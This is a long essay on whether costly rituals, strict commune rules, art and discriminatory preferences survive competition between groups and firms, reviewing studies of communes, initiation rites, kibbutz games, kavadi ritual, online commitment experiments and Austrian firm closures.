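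Bader and his co-authors followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. Of the religious communes, 86 percent survived, compared with 78 percent of the others. They then adjusted for each commune's size, age, location, leadership, land ownership, shared meals, shared income and joining fee. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive, but religion no longer made a statistically significant difference.

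The paper's claim that earlier researchers had "almost invariably reached the wrong conclusion" is too strong. Before the adjustments, a religious commune's odds of survival were about 1.8 times those of a non-religious one. Afterwards they were still about 1.5 times as high, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out there being no effect. Missing information had also reduced the sample to 233 communes, which made any real effect harder to detect.

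Adjusting for age may also remove part of the effect the study was looking for. If religion helps communes survive their difficult early years, the remaining religious communes will be older, and they were, by about three and a half years. Bader and colleagues accept that religion may have helped indirectly in this way. They also found that it may have hurt indirectly, because only 37 percent of religious communes owned their land, compared with nearly 58 percent of the rest.

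The study is a weaker test of sacrifice than of religion. Its closest measures of strictness were joining fees, income sharing and rural location, none of which had a significant effect. It had no data on taboos, dress or ritual, and the directories it used left out traditional monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest communities in the country.

### Painful rites and war

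Someone who shirks farm work leaves the others with less food, but someone who runs away in battle may get them killed. If painful rites help men trust each other, they should be most common where men need that trust most.

In *Scars for war*, Sosis, Kress and Boster (2007) compared male rites in 60 societies from a standard sample of the world's cultures. Eighteen students read the ethnographies and recorded 19 kinds of rite, including scarring, circumcision and tooth pulling. Four graduate students then rated a short description of each society's rites, without knowing the society's name or what the researchers expected to find. Their combined ratings gave each society a score from 1 to 13.

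The Eastern Toraja of Indonesia scored 13. Their boys underwent genital cutting every year from the age of six to fifteen, and in a public ceremony they had to endure cuts and burns without showing pain. The Pawnee of North America scored 1, because their only recorded rite was face painting by men.

Warfare predicted these scores better than anything else the researchers measured, but it accounted for only about a sixth of the variation. The 39 societies that fought at least once every two years averaged 8.6, compared with 5.2 for the other 21. However, the Yakut of Siberia rarely fought but scored 13, while the Ganda of East Africa fought often and scored 1.

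Societies where men worked together to get food or shared it widely did not have more painful rites than others. Sosis and colleagues suggest that people can respond to a selfish hunter by refusing to share with him next time, whereas a warrior whose companions desert him may not live to retaliate.

The results also count against the idea that the rites mainly advertise a man's quality to women. Societies where men can have several wives, and so compete harder for them, had more painful rites, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how often each society fought.

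The kind of enemy also seemed to matter. Scars, piercings and genital cutting were more common in societies that fought other cultures, while societies that fought only among themselves more often used body paint, isolation or toxic substances, which leave no visible mark. A permanent mark makes it harder to desert to a foreign enemy, but it is a disadvantage when today's enemy could be next year's ally. Sosis and his co-authors treat this finding cautiously because the frequency of fighting could also explain the difference. Every society with foreign wars fought often, compared with only 40 percent of those with purely internal wars.

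Painful rites might also cause wars by turning boys into violent men. The researchers reply that this would not explain why permanent marks are associated with foreign wars, but that association is the finding they trust least. A better test would follow societies over time to see whether rites became harsher before or after wars began.

The study doesn't show whether these rites helped groups to win, because it has no data on which societies won their wars, grew or disappeared. Competition between groups may have spread the rites, or frightened people may have demanded proof of loyalty from each other whether or not it made them safer.

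One result suggests that formal punishment could replace the rites. Societies with marked differences of rank had milder rites, even after the researchers controlled for how often the societies fought. Sosis and his colleagues note that chiefdoms and states can punish deserters with fines or prison, so they may have less need for painful proof of commitment. However, the link with rank disappeared once the researchers controlled for how people got their food, so it may instead reflect the harsher rites of hunter-gatherers.

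It is also unclear whether the pain proves anything. Cronk (2005) warns in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena* that researchers often start with a practice that looks remarkably costly and then ask whether costly signalling explains it, which biases them toward that answer. Some hardship or expense serves only to get a message across. A ceremony may need to frighten boys so that they remember it, whether or not it deters the uncommitted.

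Signals can also benefit senders while harming receivers. Cronk's examples are elites who use religious language to justify their position and older people who tell the young to obey. Initiation could work similarly, since boys bear most of the pain and older men usually decide what the rite requires.

### How quickly groups replace each other

Competition between groups can remove harmful norms only as fast as groups fail or change. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) estimated how often groups failed in New Guinea, where ethnographers had recorded many small societies that fought their neighbours without a state to stop them. About 2 to 31 percent of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on the area.

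Most members of a defeated group usually survived. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) describes the typical case, in which neighbours weakened a group over several years and then defeated it badly. Its members decided they were no longer safe and moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere. Meanwhile, successful groups grew and eventually split in two.

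Soltis and colleagues concluded that a single beneficial norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose that one group in ten has a norm that protects it completely from extinction, and that copies of randomly chosen survivors replace the groups that disappear. The time until nine groups in ten have the norm depends on how often the unprotected groups fail:

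| Unprotected groups that disappear per generation | Time for the norm to spread from 10 to 90 percent of groups |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 5,400 years |
| 10 percent | 1,040 years |
| 20 percent | 490 years |
| 31 percent | 300 years |

No real norm gives complete protection. One that cuts the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 10 percent per generation would take about 930 years to spread this far.

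Harmful norms disappear just as slowly. A custom that raises a group's risk of extinction from 10 to 20 percent takes about 930 years to fall from nine groups in ten to one in ten. People can invent many new customs in that time, including worse ones. So a society may have wasteful or damaging customs even if it competes fiercely with its neighbours.

Soltis and his co-authors therefore thought that group extinction was too slow to explain rapid cultural change, though it might help explain how large, complex societies developed over thousands of years. Faster change would have to come from people copying successful neighbours or moving to join them.

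Conquest by a large, well-organised people can also be faster. The Nuer of what is now South Sudan roughly quadrupled their territory between about 1820 and 1880, mostly at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka, many of whom became Nuer. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly traced this expansion partly to marriage customs. A Nuer groom's family had to give the bride's family more cattle than a Dinka family did, so the Nuer kept larger herds and needed more pasture. The custom may thus have helped the Nuer expand, although nobody had adopted it for that purpose.

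### The dispute over cultural group selection

In 2016 Richerson, Boyd and many co-authors used evidence of this kind in a general defence of cultural group selection. They argued that the theory makes several falsifiable claims: people inherit norms culturally, groups differ in their norms, and those differences often decide which groups succeed. They also estimated how much groups must differ for a norm to spread when it disadvantages the people who follow it, and argued from measured cultural differences that real groups often differ enough. They acknowledged that most of the evidence was qualitative and that there were still no precise estimates of the theory's importance.

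Several critics questioned the measurements. Robert Ross and Quentin Atkinson pointed out that customs often change gradually with distance. If each village in a long valley differs only slightly from the next, researchers who sample only the two ends will find what look like two distinct groups, although no boundary separates them. Competition in such a valley has fewer differences to select among, because the nearest rivals are also the most alike. Agustin Fuentes and Marc Kissel also thought that *F*<sub>ST</sub>, the statistic that measures how much of the variation lies between groups, had been misapplied.

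Carlos Santana and colleagues raised a different problem. A less successful group seldom copies everything a more successful one does, and the theory may not explain why it copies some traits and not others. Their example was religious syncretism, in which people combine an imported religion with older practices. If a converted people adopted the new god but kept the old festivals, the success of the group that exported the religion would be weak evidence about whether the festivals were useful.

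Manvir Singh, Luke Glowacki and Richard Wrangham proposed instead that self-interested people may create rules by bargaining and by coercing others, without any competition between groups. A rule that makes young men endure pain or hand over wealth might then last because those who enforce it gain from it, even if the group as a whole loses.

Peter Turchin and Thomas Currie were more sympathetic, accepting that real societies often meet the theory's assumptions. But they wanted researchers to test its predictions against those of rival theories, using historical and archaeological data. The commune and initiation studies do not provide that test. The commune study measures survival but does not show that stricter communes replaced laxer ones, and the initiation study does not measure survival.

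### Carved canoes and painted pots

Art raises the same question as ritual, because carving and painting take time that people could spend on food or defence. Decoration may persist because it uses so few resources that selection against it is weak.

In a 2008 study, Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich looked for evidence of selection in Polynesian canoes by comparing 96 functional features and 38 symbolic ones across eleven island cultures. Functional features included how builders attached the outrigger, the float that steadies a canoe. Symbolic features included carved figures and other decoration. The functional features had changed more slowly as people settled new islands.

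A simple model shows why this suggests selection. Suppose an island has 100 canoe builders, and each occasionally invents a new carving. If nobody prefers one carving to another, any new one has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually replacing all the others. With ten times as many builders, there would be ten times as many inventions, but each would be a tenth as likely to replace the rest. So carvings would replace each other at the same rate as a single builder invents them, however many builders there are.

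Suppose a change to the hull makes a canoe slightly worse, so that other builders are 5 percent less likely to copy it. In the Moran process, the change has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of taking over. Once builders have a good hull, most changes will be harmful, so the hull will change much more slowly than the carvings. Canoes with poor hulls also tend to be lost at sea.

This comparison shows that the choice of carving matters little, but not that carving itself takes little time and effort, because a skilled carver might spend weeks on the stern whichever figure they chose. Rogers and Ehrlich compared decorations with each other. Measuring what builders gave up by decorating their canoes would require comparing them with similar builders who did not.

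The decoration may have changed quickly because islanders wanted canoes that looked different from their neighbours', or because chiefs wanted more impressive canoes than their rivals had. In both cases the carving would have served a social purpose, and the changes in design would not have been random.

Archaeologists have tested whether potters simply copied each other at random. In the standard model, each of *N* potters copies a randomly chosen pot but invents a new motif with probability *μ*. After a long time, the chance that two pots have the same motif is about

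1/(1 + 2*Nμ*).

With 50 potters who invent something new 1 percent of the time, two pots have the same motif half the time. Matches will be more common than this if potters prefer popular motifs, and less common if they prefer rare ones.

Fraser Neiman found in 1995 that decoration on prehistoric pottery from Illinois was broadly consistent with random copying. In 2004 Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan found that the same model fitted the popularity of American baby names. But when Shennan and James Wilkinson studied early farmers' pottery from the Merzbach valley in Germany, the later pots had more varied decoration than the model predicted, apparently because their makers preferred novelty.

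Even a good fit is only weak evidence that individual potters chose at random. If some potters copied popular designs and others avoided them, the two preferences could cancel out and leave a pattern that looks random. Like the canoe study, these tests concern the choice between motifs, so a population could fit the random-copying pattern even if it punished anyone who sold a plain pot.

### Why people make music

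Almost every known society has music, and skilled musicians often practise for thousands of hours. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake, which people enjoy because it satisfies several tastes that evolved for other reasons. Music might similarly please parts of the mind that evolved to process speech and other sounds. On this account, music persists because people enjoy it and competition has never been severe enough to remove it.

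Darwin thought music helped people attract mates, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller later developed this idea. Miriam Mosing and colleagues tested it in 2015 with data on more than 10,000 Swedish twins and found little support. More musical people did not generally have more sexual partners, although men with greater musical achievements had more children. Modern Sweden may be a poor guide to the conditions in which music evolved, but the result gives no reason to think music survives mainly as courtship.

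Edward Hagen and Gregory Bryant proposed in 2003 that music and dance show outsiders how well a group works together. Performing in time takes long practice, so strangers cannot easily pass as an established group. When Hagen and Bryant altered a piece of music so that its parts were out of time, listeners judged the performers to be a weaker coalition. This shows that people can judge from music how well a group works together, but not that groups that performed well gained more allies or suffered fewer attacks.

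Samuel Mehr and Max Krasnow suggested that lullabies are a different signal, one that shows a baby that a parent is paying attention. Babies need to know this, and singing is fairly good evidence of it because the baby can hear that the parent is close by and not busy with something else. The music helps both singer and listener, and it takes only a few minutes of the parent's time.

Each of these theories may be right about a different kind of music, since a war dance and a lullaby need not have the same explanation. So few societies lack music that researchers cannot easily test the theories by comparing societies with and without it. They therefore have much less direct evidence about whether music helps groups survive than about whether strict rules help communes survive.

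### Who benefits from making art

André, Baumard and Boyer (2023), in *Cultural evolution from the producers' standpoint*, ask why people produce culture, whereas most theories ask why audiences remember a story or enjoy a tune. Listeners' pleasure in Mozart's music does not benefit Mozart, who trained for years to write it, unless they give him something in return. They argue that people will be motivated to produce culture only if doing so ultimately benefits them or their relatives biologically.

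In the simplest cases, both sides gain. A parent who sings a baby to sleep helps a child who shares the parent's genes. An athlete who wins a contest gains status, and spectators learn who is strong. On Pentecost Island in the Pacific, men jump from tall wooden towers with vines tied to their ankles, which lets them show their courage to women and other men.

In other cases, the maker gains at the audience's expense. Some cult leaders take money, labour and sex from their followers. André and colleagues also point to healers and diviners, who may gain wealth and prestige from rituals that do little for their clients. Ghosts and spirits hold people's attention, and specialists know how to use that. A useless cure may still comfort a frightened patient, so it takes field research to tell whether a particular client loses.

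A practice can survive even though it harms the people who pay for it. If diviners gain from divination, they have a reason to improve it, teach it and defend it against sceptics. Competition among them may make divination more persuasive without making it more accurate. Competition would work against the practice only if clients became better at recognising useless advice.

The argument goes too far if it implies that every artist must gain something. Evolution could have produced a general desire for attention, or a general love of skilful work, that was useful on average even if it led some people to spend their lives on paintings that nobody wants. The account also offers only plausible examples, but a full test would measure what makers and audiences gained and lost.

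It also suggests that decorating canoes may have earned food for the carver and prestige for the chief without improving the canoe or helping the crew. The carving would then survive for as long as chiefs wanted it, whether or not islanders believed it made the canoe faster.

### Practices that ruined or shrank their groups

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl in what is now South Africa, reported a message from the ancestors. If the Xhosa killed their cattle, destroyed their grain and stopped planting, the dead would rise, new herds would appear and the British would disappear. The Xhosa had recently lost a long war against the British, and a lung disease from Europe was already killing their cattle.

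Many people obeyed. When the prophecy failed, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle and put more pressure on them. According to the historian Jeff Peires, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Tens of thousands more left to look for work in the Cape Colony, whose government then took much of the Xhosa's land.

Most of those who killed their cattle did so to bring back the dead and save their people, so the episode tells us little about practices that people value for their own sake. But it shows how quickly people can adopt a ruinous sacrifice. The episode took little more than a year, while competition between groups in New Guinea would have needed centuries to remove a harmful custom. Commitment and social pressure, which help strict communes survive, here made it harder for people to stop the killing.

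The Shakers, a Christian sect that settled in America in 1774, declined much more slowly. They owned property jointly and required celibacy, so the only way they could replace members who died or left was to recruit outsiders or raise other people's children. If an average member stayed for 25 years, a community needed new members equal to 4 percent of its membership every year to stay the same size.

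The Shakers were celibate, but census records from 1850 to 1880 suggest that their farms and workshops were generally about as productive as others. Their difficulty was recruitment. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) describes the economist John Murray's proposal that people joined and left depending on how living standards among the Shakers compared with those outside. On this account, a community that depends on recruits will shrink as life outside improves, even if its own members are no worse off than before. The Shakers had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and only a handful by the early twenty-first.

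The Shakers are a great success by the standard of the commune studies, because they have lasted about 250 years, but a failure by the standard of population growth. The Hutterites are also strict and share their property, but they have large families and grew from a few hundred settlers in the 1870s to more than 40,000 people. Counting rules, as Sosis and Bressler did, cannot capture this difference because it depends on what the rules require.

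A group can also survive by giving up the values that set it apart. The Oneida Community, which began in New York State in 1848, practised group marriage and shared its property. Its leaders treated profit and efficient industry as signs of righteousness, so they were vulnerable when the depression that began in 1873 and competition from larger firms reduced profits. Its members gave up group marriage in 1879 and soon turned the community into an ordinary company, which became famous for its silverware.

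### What survivorship hides

Historians know most about the groups that lasted. Suppose half of all strict communes collapse after a year and leave no records, the other half last 20 years, and every lax commune lasts 12 years. Strict communes would then last 10.5 years on average, but a historian relying on written records would calculate an average of 20. The historian might conclude that strictness helps communes last longer, when on average it shortens their lives.

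Modern data can have the same problem. Bader and colleagues could not find out what had happened to 96 of the 550 communes on their original list, so they left them out of the analysis. They thought many of these had probably closed. If closed communes of one kind were harder to trace than those of another, the survival rates would be misleading.

A commune's survival is also little evidence of how well it served the people who joined it. Strict rules may drive out half of the founders and leave a small, devoted group that lasts for decades. Those who left might reasonably say that the commune had failed them. Sociologists have similarly criticised longevity as a measure of success, because a commune can last without achieving the aims that people joined it to pursue.

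Practices can disappear even when the people survive. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported in 2025 that the Northern Aché of Paraguay did not dance, and did not sing to their babies. Parents calmed their infants with smiles, funny faces and playful talk. Related peoples do dance and sing lullabies, so the Northern Aché probably once did too, and may have lost both when their population collapsed. Neither practice need have been a burden, because in a small enough population a song can disappear when the last few people who know it die before anyone learns it.

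## Experiments with people on costly ritual and group competition

If strict communes last longer, their rules may have made members more cooperative, or may only have deterred people who weren't already cooperative. Historical records can't easily separate these explanations, but an experiment can, by randomly assigning people to a demanding practice and then measuring how they treat each other. The distinction matters to any group considering such a practice, because a ritual that makes people more cooperative would work on existing members, while one that only screens people helps only if uncooperative people stay away.

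### Prayer and restraint on the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli commune. Traditionally, its members share all income equally and the community pays for their food, housing and electricity, so each member can live well at the others' expense. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, modelled this temptation with a game that 558 members of 18 kibbutzim played at home. Seven of the kibbutzim were religious, and the researchers compared them with secular ones of similar size, age, wealth and degree of privatisation.

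Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz had access to an envelope containing 100 shekels, then worth about $25. Each decided privately how much to take. If the amounts totaled more than 100, both players got nothing. Otherwise they kept what they had taken, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and split it equally. If one player took 20 and the other took 60, the 20 left over became 30, and they ended up with 35 and 75. As long as the total stayed below 100, leaving a shekel in the envelope cost a player a quarter of a shekel and gave the partner three quarters.

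| Players | Average amount taken (shekels) |
|---|---|
| Religious men who attended synagogue daily | 27.2 |
| Other religious men | 33.1 |
| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |

Orthodox men and women follow the same food laws and Sabbath rules, but only the men have to pray in public three times a day. If collective ritual encourages restraint, Orthodox men should take less than Orthodox women, and on average they did. Secular men and women took almost the same amount, so a general difference between the sexes does not explain the result.

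The evidence about daily prayer is weaker than the averages suggest. Men decided for themselves how often to attend, and the most devoted members may both pray more and take less. When Ruffle and Sosis adjusted for time spent on the kibbutz and for what players expected their partners to take, the gap between the two groups of religious men also shrank from 5.9 shekels to 2.7, which is well within the statistical uncertainty. But that adjustment may be too strict, because men who prayed daily expected their partners to take less, and prayer may help produce this trust.

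The comparison between religious and secular kibbutzim is even weaker. Religious members took about 32 shekels on average and secular members about 30, yet Ruffle and Sosis report that religious members took 7.2 shekels less after statistical adjustment. Their equation includes time on the kibbutz only for religious members, and outside jobs and meals in the communal dining hall only for secular members. The 7.2 shekels is therefore the gap between a religious member who has just arrived and a secular member who works on the kibbutz and never eats in its dining hall. With average values for all three variables, the same equation predicts that religious members take about 1.5 shekels more.

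Both kinds of kibbutz member took less than city residents, who took 35.6 shekels in an earlier study. But kibbutz members took 35.2 when they played with someone from the city, so their restraint did not extend to outsiders. Ruffle and Sosis also describe a 1992 study by John Orbell and colleagues, in which churchgoing was correlated with cooperation among Mormons in Logan, Utah, but not among their non-Mormon neighbours or among churchgoers in a less religious part of Oregon.

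### Pain and donations in Mauritius

In the kavadi, a ritual performed during the Hindu festival of Thaipusam in Mauritius, some worshippers pierce their bodies with needles and skewers. They carry heavy bamboo structures and drag carts hooked to their skin for over four hours, then climb barefoot to a mountain temple. Other worshippers sing and pray together.

For *Extreme Rituals Promote Prosociality* (2013), Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues studied 86 people in three groups: kavadi performers, observers who had walked alongside them, and people who had taken part in the collective prayer. Everyone received 200 rupees, about two days' wages for an unskilled worker, and could give any part of it anonymously to the temple. According to UConn Today's *The Puzzle of Extreme Rituals*, performers and observers gave more than twice as much as the prayer group. ScienceNordic's *Extreme rituals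 enhance social cohesion* reports that observers gave the most. People who reported more pain also gave more, and Patheos' *Extreme rituals promote prosociality* (2014) notes that this was true of both performers and observers.

Nobody assigned people to these groups, so the kavadi may attract those who are already generous or especially devoted to the temple. Dolan (2013), in *Painful and extreme rituals enhance social cohesion and charity*, quotes the researchers as saying that suffering "predicts prosociality". The design supports "predicts" better than "promote", the verb in the title of the researchers' paper.

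The observers' generosity is hard to explain with the theory that pain reveals who is committed, which predicts that the people who were pierced would give most. Perhaps the performers felt they had already done their share. Watching someone suffer may also affect people more than suffering does, although many observers were relatives of the performers and had done the kavadi themselves before.

*The effects of extreme rituals on moral behavior*, a second field experiment, found a similar gap. It measured honesty with a die-roll task and found that extreme rituals made observers, but not performers, more honest. If the benefit goes mainly to the audience, the performer endures the ritual while others gain. To survive, the practice would then need the community to reward performers in some way, or it would need to give communities that have it a strong enough advantage.

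### Paying to show commitment

*The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) reports four online experiments, with about 1,400 Americans, that tested screening and change separately. The researchers first recorded how each player's contributions to a shared pool depended on what others gave. They classed the players who matched other people's contributions, about half, as cooperative, and the rest, who gave little or stopped matching when others gave a lot, as selfish.

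In the first three experiments, players then chose between a group that was free to join and one that required them to destroy a little of their money to show that they intended to contribute generously. This fee was 5 cents for half the players and 30 cents for the others. Each player joined three people who had made the same choice and decided how much of $2, less any fee, to put into a pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four. In the second and third experiments, groups also competed in pairs, and the one with the larger pool took a quarter of the other's.

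Cooperative players were more likely to pay the fee. In the first experiment, 42 percent of them did, compared with 26 percent of selfish players. Members of groups that charged a fee also contributed a larger share of their remaining money, 60 to 68 percent in the three experiments, compared with 47 to 50 percent in free groups.

In the first experiment, selfish players were more likely to pay the higher fee, though it should have kept more of them out. At 5 cents, 45 percent of cooperative players and 20 percent of selfish ones paid. At 30 cents, 38 percent of cooperative players and 33 percent of selfish ones did. Lang and colleagues suspect that some selfish players took the high fee as a sign that they would find generous people to exploit.

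The fourth experiment assigned players to groups at random. Players who had to pay a fee contributed 58 percent of their remaining money, compared with 55 percent for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the fee seems to have revealed people's willingness to cooperate without doing much to create it.

Lang and colleagues also simulated average earnings by regrouping the players at random 1,000 times. These figures already subtract the fee:

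| Experiment | Free group (5-cent option) | 5-cent group | Free group (30-cent option) | 30-cent group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose, no rival team | $2.94 | $3.18 | $2.92 | $2.69 |
| Players choose, rival team | $3.16 | $3.49 | $3.38 | $3.71 |
| Players choose, rival team, fee taken from a separate bonus | $3.29 | $4.19 | $3.66 | $3.57 |
| Random assignment, rival team | $3.55 | $3.30 | $3.35 | $3.06 |

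When players chose their groups, those who paid a 5-cent fee always earned more, but those who paid 30 cents earned more in only one of three experiments. When players could not choose, the groups that paid a fee earned less at both prices.

The first experiment shows why the size of the fee matters. Members of a group with no fee who each contribute 47 percent of their $2 earn $2.94 each. Members who have paid a 30-cent fee have $1.70 left and must contribute 73 percent of it to earn as much. After a 5-cent fee, they need to contribute only 51 percent of what remains.

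Fee groups can gain this way without anyone becoming more generous, because they draw cooperative players away from the free groups. Their advantage therefore depends on there being free groups. If every group charged the fee, selfish players would have no free group to join, and everyone would be in much the same position as the players in the fourth experiment. An exchange that imposed a costly ritual on all the agents already trading there would have the same problem.

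Players who chose to pay were also more willing to harm their rivals. In the second experiment, 44 percent of them said they would give up an extra dollar to destroy $2 of the other team's pool, compared with 31 percent of players in free groups. This difference disappeared when the researchers assigned players to groups at random.

Burning a few cents online is very different from an initiation that frightens people and leaves them with lifelong shared memories. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who had to read sexual words aloud before joining a discussion group valued the group more than women who had an easier initiation. Later studies found similar effects with electric shocks and other discomforts. But a 2022 study of university fraternities by Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas, cited by Lang and colleagues, found no reliable link between the severity of hazing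 and members' later commitment.

### Competition between firms and trust

Competition between groups might also make people cooperate without any ritual. *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) treats firms as the competing groups. Francois explains in *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018) that a firm that cannot get its workers to cooperate is likely to lose to one that can. If so, people in competitive industries should have more experience of cooperation and be more likely to say that others can be trusted as a result.

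Francois and colleagues found this pattern in a 2004 survey of American workers. In industries where the 50 largest firms' share of sales was 10 percentage points lower, workers were about 2 percentage points more likely to say that people can be trusted. Many other differences between industries could explain this, so they looked for changes over time.

American states opened their markets to banks from other states in different years, beginning in the 1970s. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust began to rise about four years after a state's reform, and the researchers estimate that the reform added 1.6 percentage points a year. But easier credit could also have raised trust in other ways, for instance by making it easier to buy a house or find work.

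German surveys that followed the same people from 2003 to 2013 provide better evidence. On average, workers who moved to a more competitive industry became more trusting, and those who moved to a less competitive one became less trusting. Trust hardly changed among workers who stayed in the same industry. Higher pay does not explain the pattern, and people whose trust had been rising were no more likely than others to move to competitive industries.

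In a laboratory in Paris, the researchers could assign competition at random. Players met a new partner in each of 19 rounds and decided how much of 10 euros to contribute to a joint pool, which the researchers increased by half and split equally. Players got back 75 cents from each euro they contributed. The median contribution fell from around 2 euros to below 1.

Other players received their share of the pool only if their pair contributed at least as much as a rival pair. Their median contribution soon rose above 6 euros and stayed there until the last round. Afterwards, 67 percent of them said people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent of those who had played without competition. Seeing a rival contribute a lot raised trust as much as seeing a partner do so, although a generous rival could cost a player money. This suggests players were learning what people are like, not just feeling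 grateful for having done well.

But competition also changed which choice earned a player the most. If everyone contributes 10 euros, each player ends up with 15. Anyone who then held back one euro would lose the pair's entire pool and end up with 1 euro. A selfish player who expected the others to contribute everything would therefore contribute everything too. The experiment shows that competition between groups can make cooperation profitable, but not that it preserves cooperation that costs the cooperator more than it returns.

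Francois and colleagues interpret their results as support for cultural group selection. In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) accepts that cultural groups compete, but argues that people judge and redesign norms to suit their own interests instead of simply adopting them. The Paris players could have been doing that. No groups in the experiment died out or copied each other, and the surveys measured workers' trust but not whether trusting firms replaced others.

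Higher contributions need not make players better off either. Suppose each member of one pair contributes 7 euros and each member of the rival pair contributes 6. The winners end up with 13.50 euros each and the losers with 4. The average is 8.75 euros, less than the 10 each would have kept if nobody had contributed.

Competition may also build trust when it is between teams but undermine it when it is between individuals. Bauernschuster, Falck and Große (2010) studied a game in which one player entrusts money to another, who can return some of it or keep it. Recipients were less trustworthy when the people entrusting money competed with each other. The researchers suggest that recipients then saw the money as a bid for their business rather than a sign of good intentions.

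### Did the benefits exceed the costs?

A practice that takes time or resources can survive strong competition only if its benefits make up for them. In the kibbutz game, two men who each took 27.2 shekels would end up with about 61 each, compared with about 58 if each took 33.1. A gain of 3 shekels in one game is weak evidence of how much restraint is worth to people who share a budget for life, and Ruffle and Sosis did not estimate what people could have earned in the hours they spent in synagogue.

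They do cite evidence that religious kibbutzim produced more per person than secular ones in every decade of their history. Output per person is a more useful measure because it reflects any working time lost to prayer. But religious kibbutzim may also have consumed less, invested more wisely or had better political connections.

Most Tamil Hindus in Mauritius estimate that preparing for the kavadi costs more than 4,000 rupees. Even a performer who donated all 200 rupees would have given the temple less than a twentieth of that amount. The temple may benefit for years from the loyalty of performers and their families, but the study measured a single donation.

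Performers may themselves benefit from the ritual. *Effects of extreme ritual practices on psychophysiological well-being* found no lasting physical harm, and performers reported feeling healthier afterwards. Those with the most piercings tended to report the greatest improvement. Feeling better may be a good reason to take part, but it gives performers an advantage over rivals only if it also helps them earn more or attract more support.

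Lang and colleagues measured the fee and the earnings in the same units, so their study is the clearest evidence that a costly practice can earn more than it costs. In their second experiment, teams whose members had chosen to pay 30 cents won 78 percent of simulated contests, while teams whose members had declined to pay won 50 percent. But the simulation used teams of equal size, and only 29 of the 156 players offered that choice had paid. Those 29 contributed about $41 in total, and the other 127 contributed about $135.

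## What markets did to owners with costly preferences

Human markets are the closest existing test of whether competition removes owners who give up profit for something else they value. Business owners can do this for decades, whereas players in a laboratory give up a few dollars in an afternoon. Economists have studied the question most carefully for prejudice in hiring. Few of them would defend that preference, which makes it easier to separate whether a preference survives from whether it should.

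### Employers who pay to discriminate

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to satisfy. An employer prejudiced against women acts as if they cost more to employ than they do. Suppose women in some trade earn $50,000 a year and equally productive men earn $55,000. An employer who fills 20 jobs with men pays $100,000 a year more than a rival who hires women. The rival can cut prices or expand, so Becker expected competition to drive the prejudiced employer out. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1973 that only the least discriminatory employers can survive in a perfectly competitive market.

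The prediction can fail because the taste costs an employer only as much as the wage gap. As unprejudiced employers compete for women, they push women's wages up. Once women also earn $55,000, the all-male firm no longer loses money by hiring only men. Competition has then closed the wage gap without removing the prejudice, which is now cheap because few employers share it.

*Competition and Gender Prejudice* (Weber and Zulehner, 2009) tested whether prejudiced employers fail sooner. It followed 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003 and had at least five employees. Social security records don't include employers' views of women, so the study used a proxy for prejudice: the share of women on each firm's staff about a year after it opened, compared with the industry average. Firms in the lowest quarter closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle, a large difference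 given that the median survival time was just over six years. Firms with unusually many women lasted about as long as those in the middle.

A low share of women is a poor measure of prejudice in a small firm, and these firms had only 11 employees on average. An employer who ignores sex and hires five people from a pool that is 46 percent women has a 24 percent chance of hiring at most one woman. With 15 employees, the chance of hiring at most three women, the same share, is under 4 percent. The link between a low share of women and early closure was stronger among larger firms, as it should be if prejudice explains the closures.

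Bad managers might hire few women and also make other mistakes that ruin the firm. To check this, Weber and Zulehner looked at firms that were likely to have few women because few women were taking jobs in their region and industry. These firms also seemed to close sooner, which suggests that a high wage bill was the cause, whatever the employer's motive. But the estimates are imprecise, and the records don't include profits. The study is good evidence that firms with few women failed sooner, but weaker evidence that prejudice was the reason.

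Among firms that lasted at least five years, those that started with the fewest women increased their share of women the most. Weber and Zulehner think employers learned from their losses. But some of the increase would have happened anyway, because a firm with few women by chance will tend to move towards the average as it hires more people.

Austria's wage gap nevertheless stayed large for decades. In Weber and Zulehner's model, the gap persists because new prejudiced employers keep entering the market. If a tenth of new firms are prejudiced and last 4.75 years on average, while the others last 6.25 years, prejudiced firms will settle at about 8 percent of the total. Their share would keep falling if the founders of new firms copied the survivors, but they do not.

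### Where discrimination lasted

Becker expected prejudiced employers to last indefinitely where they faced little competition, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) explains. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, found evidence of this in American plants. Among plants with a lot of power over their prices, those that employed more women were more profitable, so the others were apparently giving up profit to discriminate. But over five years, the plants with fewer women did not grow noticeably more slowly and were no more likely to change owners.

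This conflicts with the Austrian result, but the two studies covered very different firms. A start-up usually has little profit to spare, while an established plant with few rivals can spend some of its profit on a prejudice every year. Five years may also be too short to see a slow decline. Sandra Black and Philip Strahan reported in 2001 that after American states opened their banking markets to more competition, men's wages in banking fell by about 12 percent, while women's fell by only 3 percent. When the banks were protected from competition, they had apparently shared their extra profits mainly with men.

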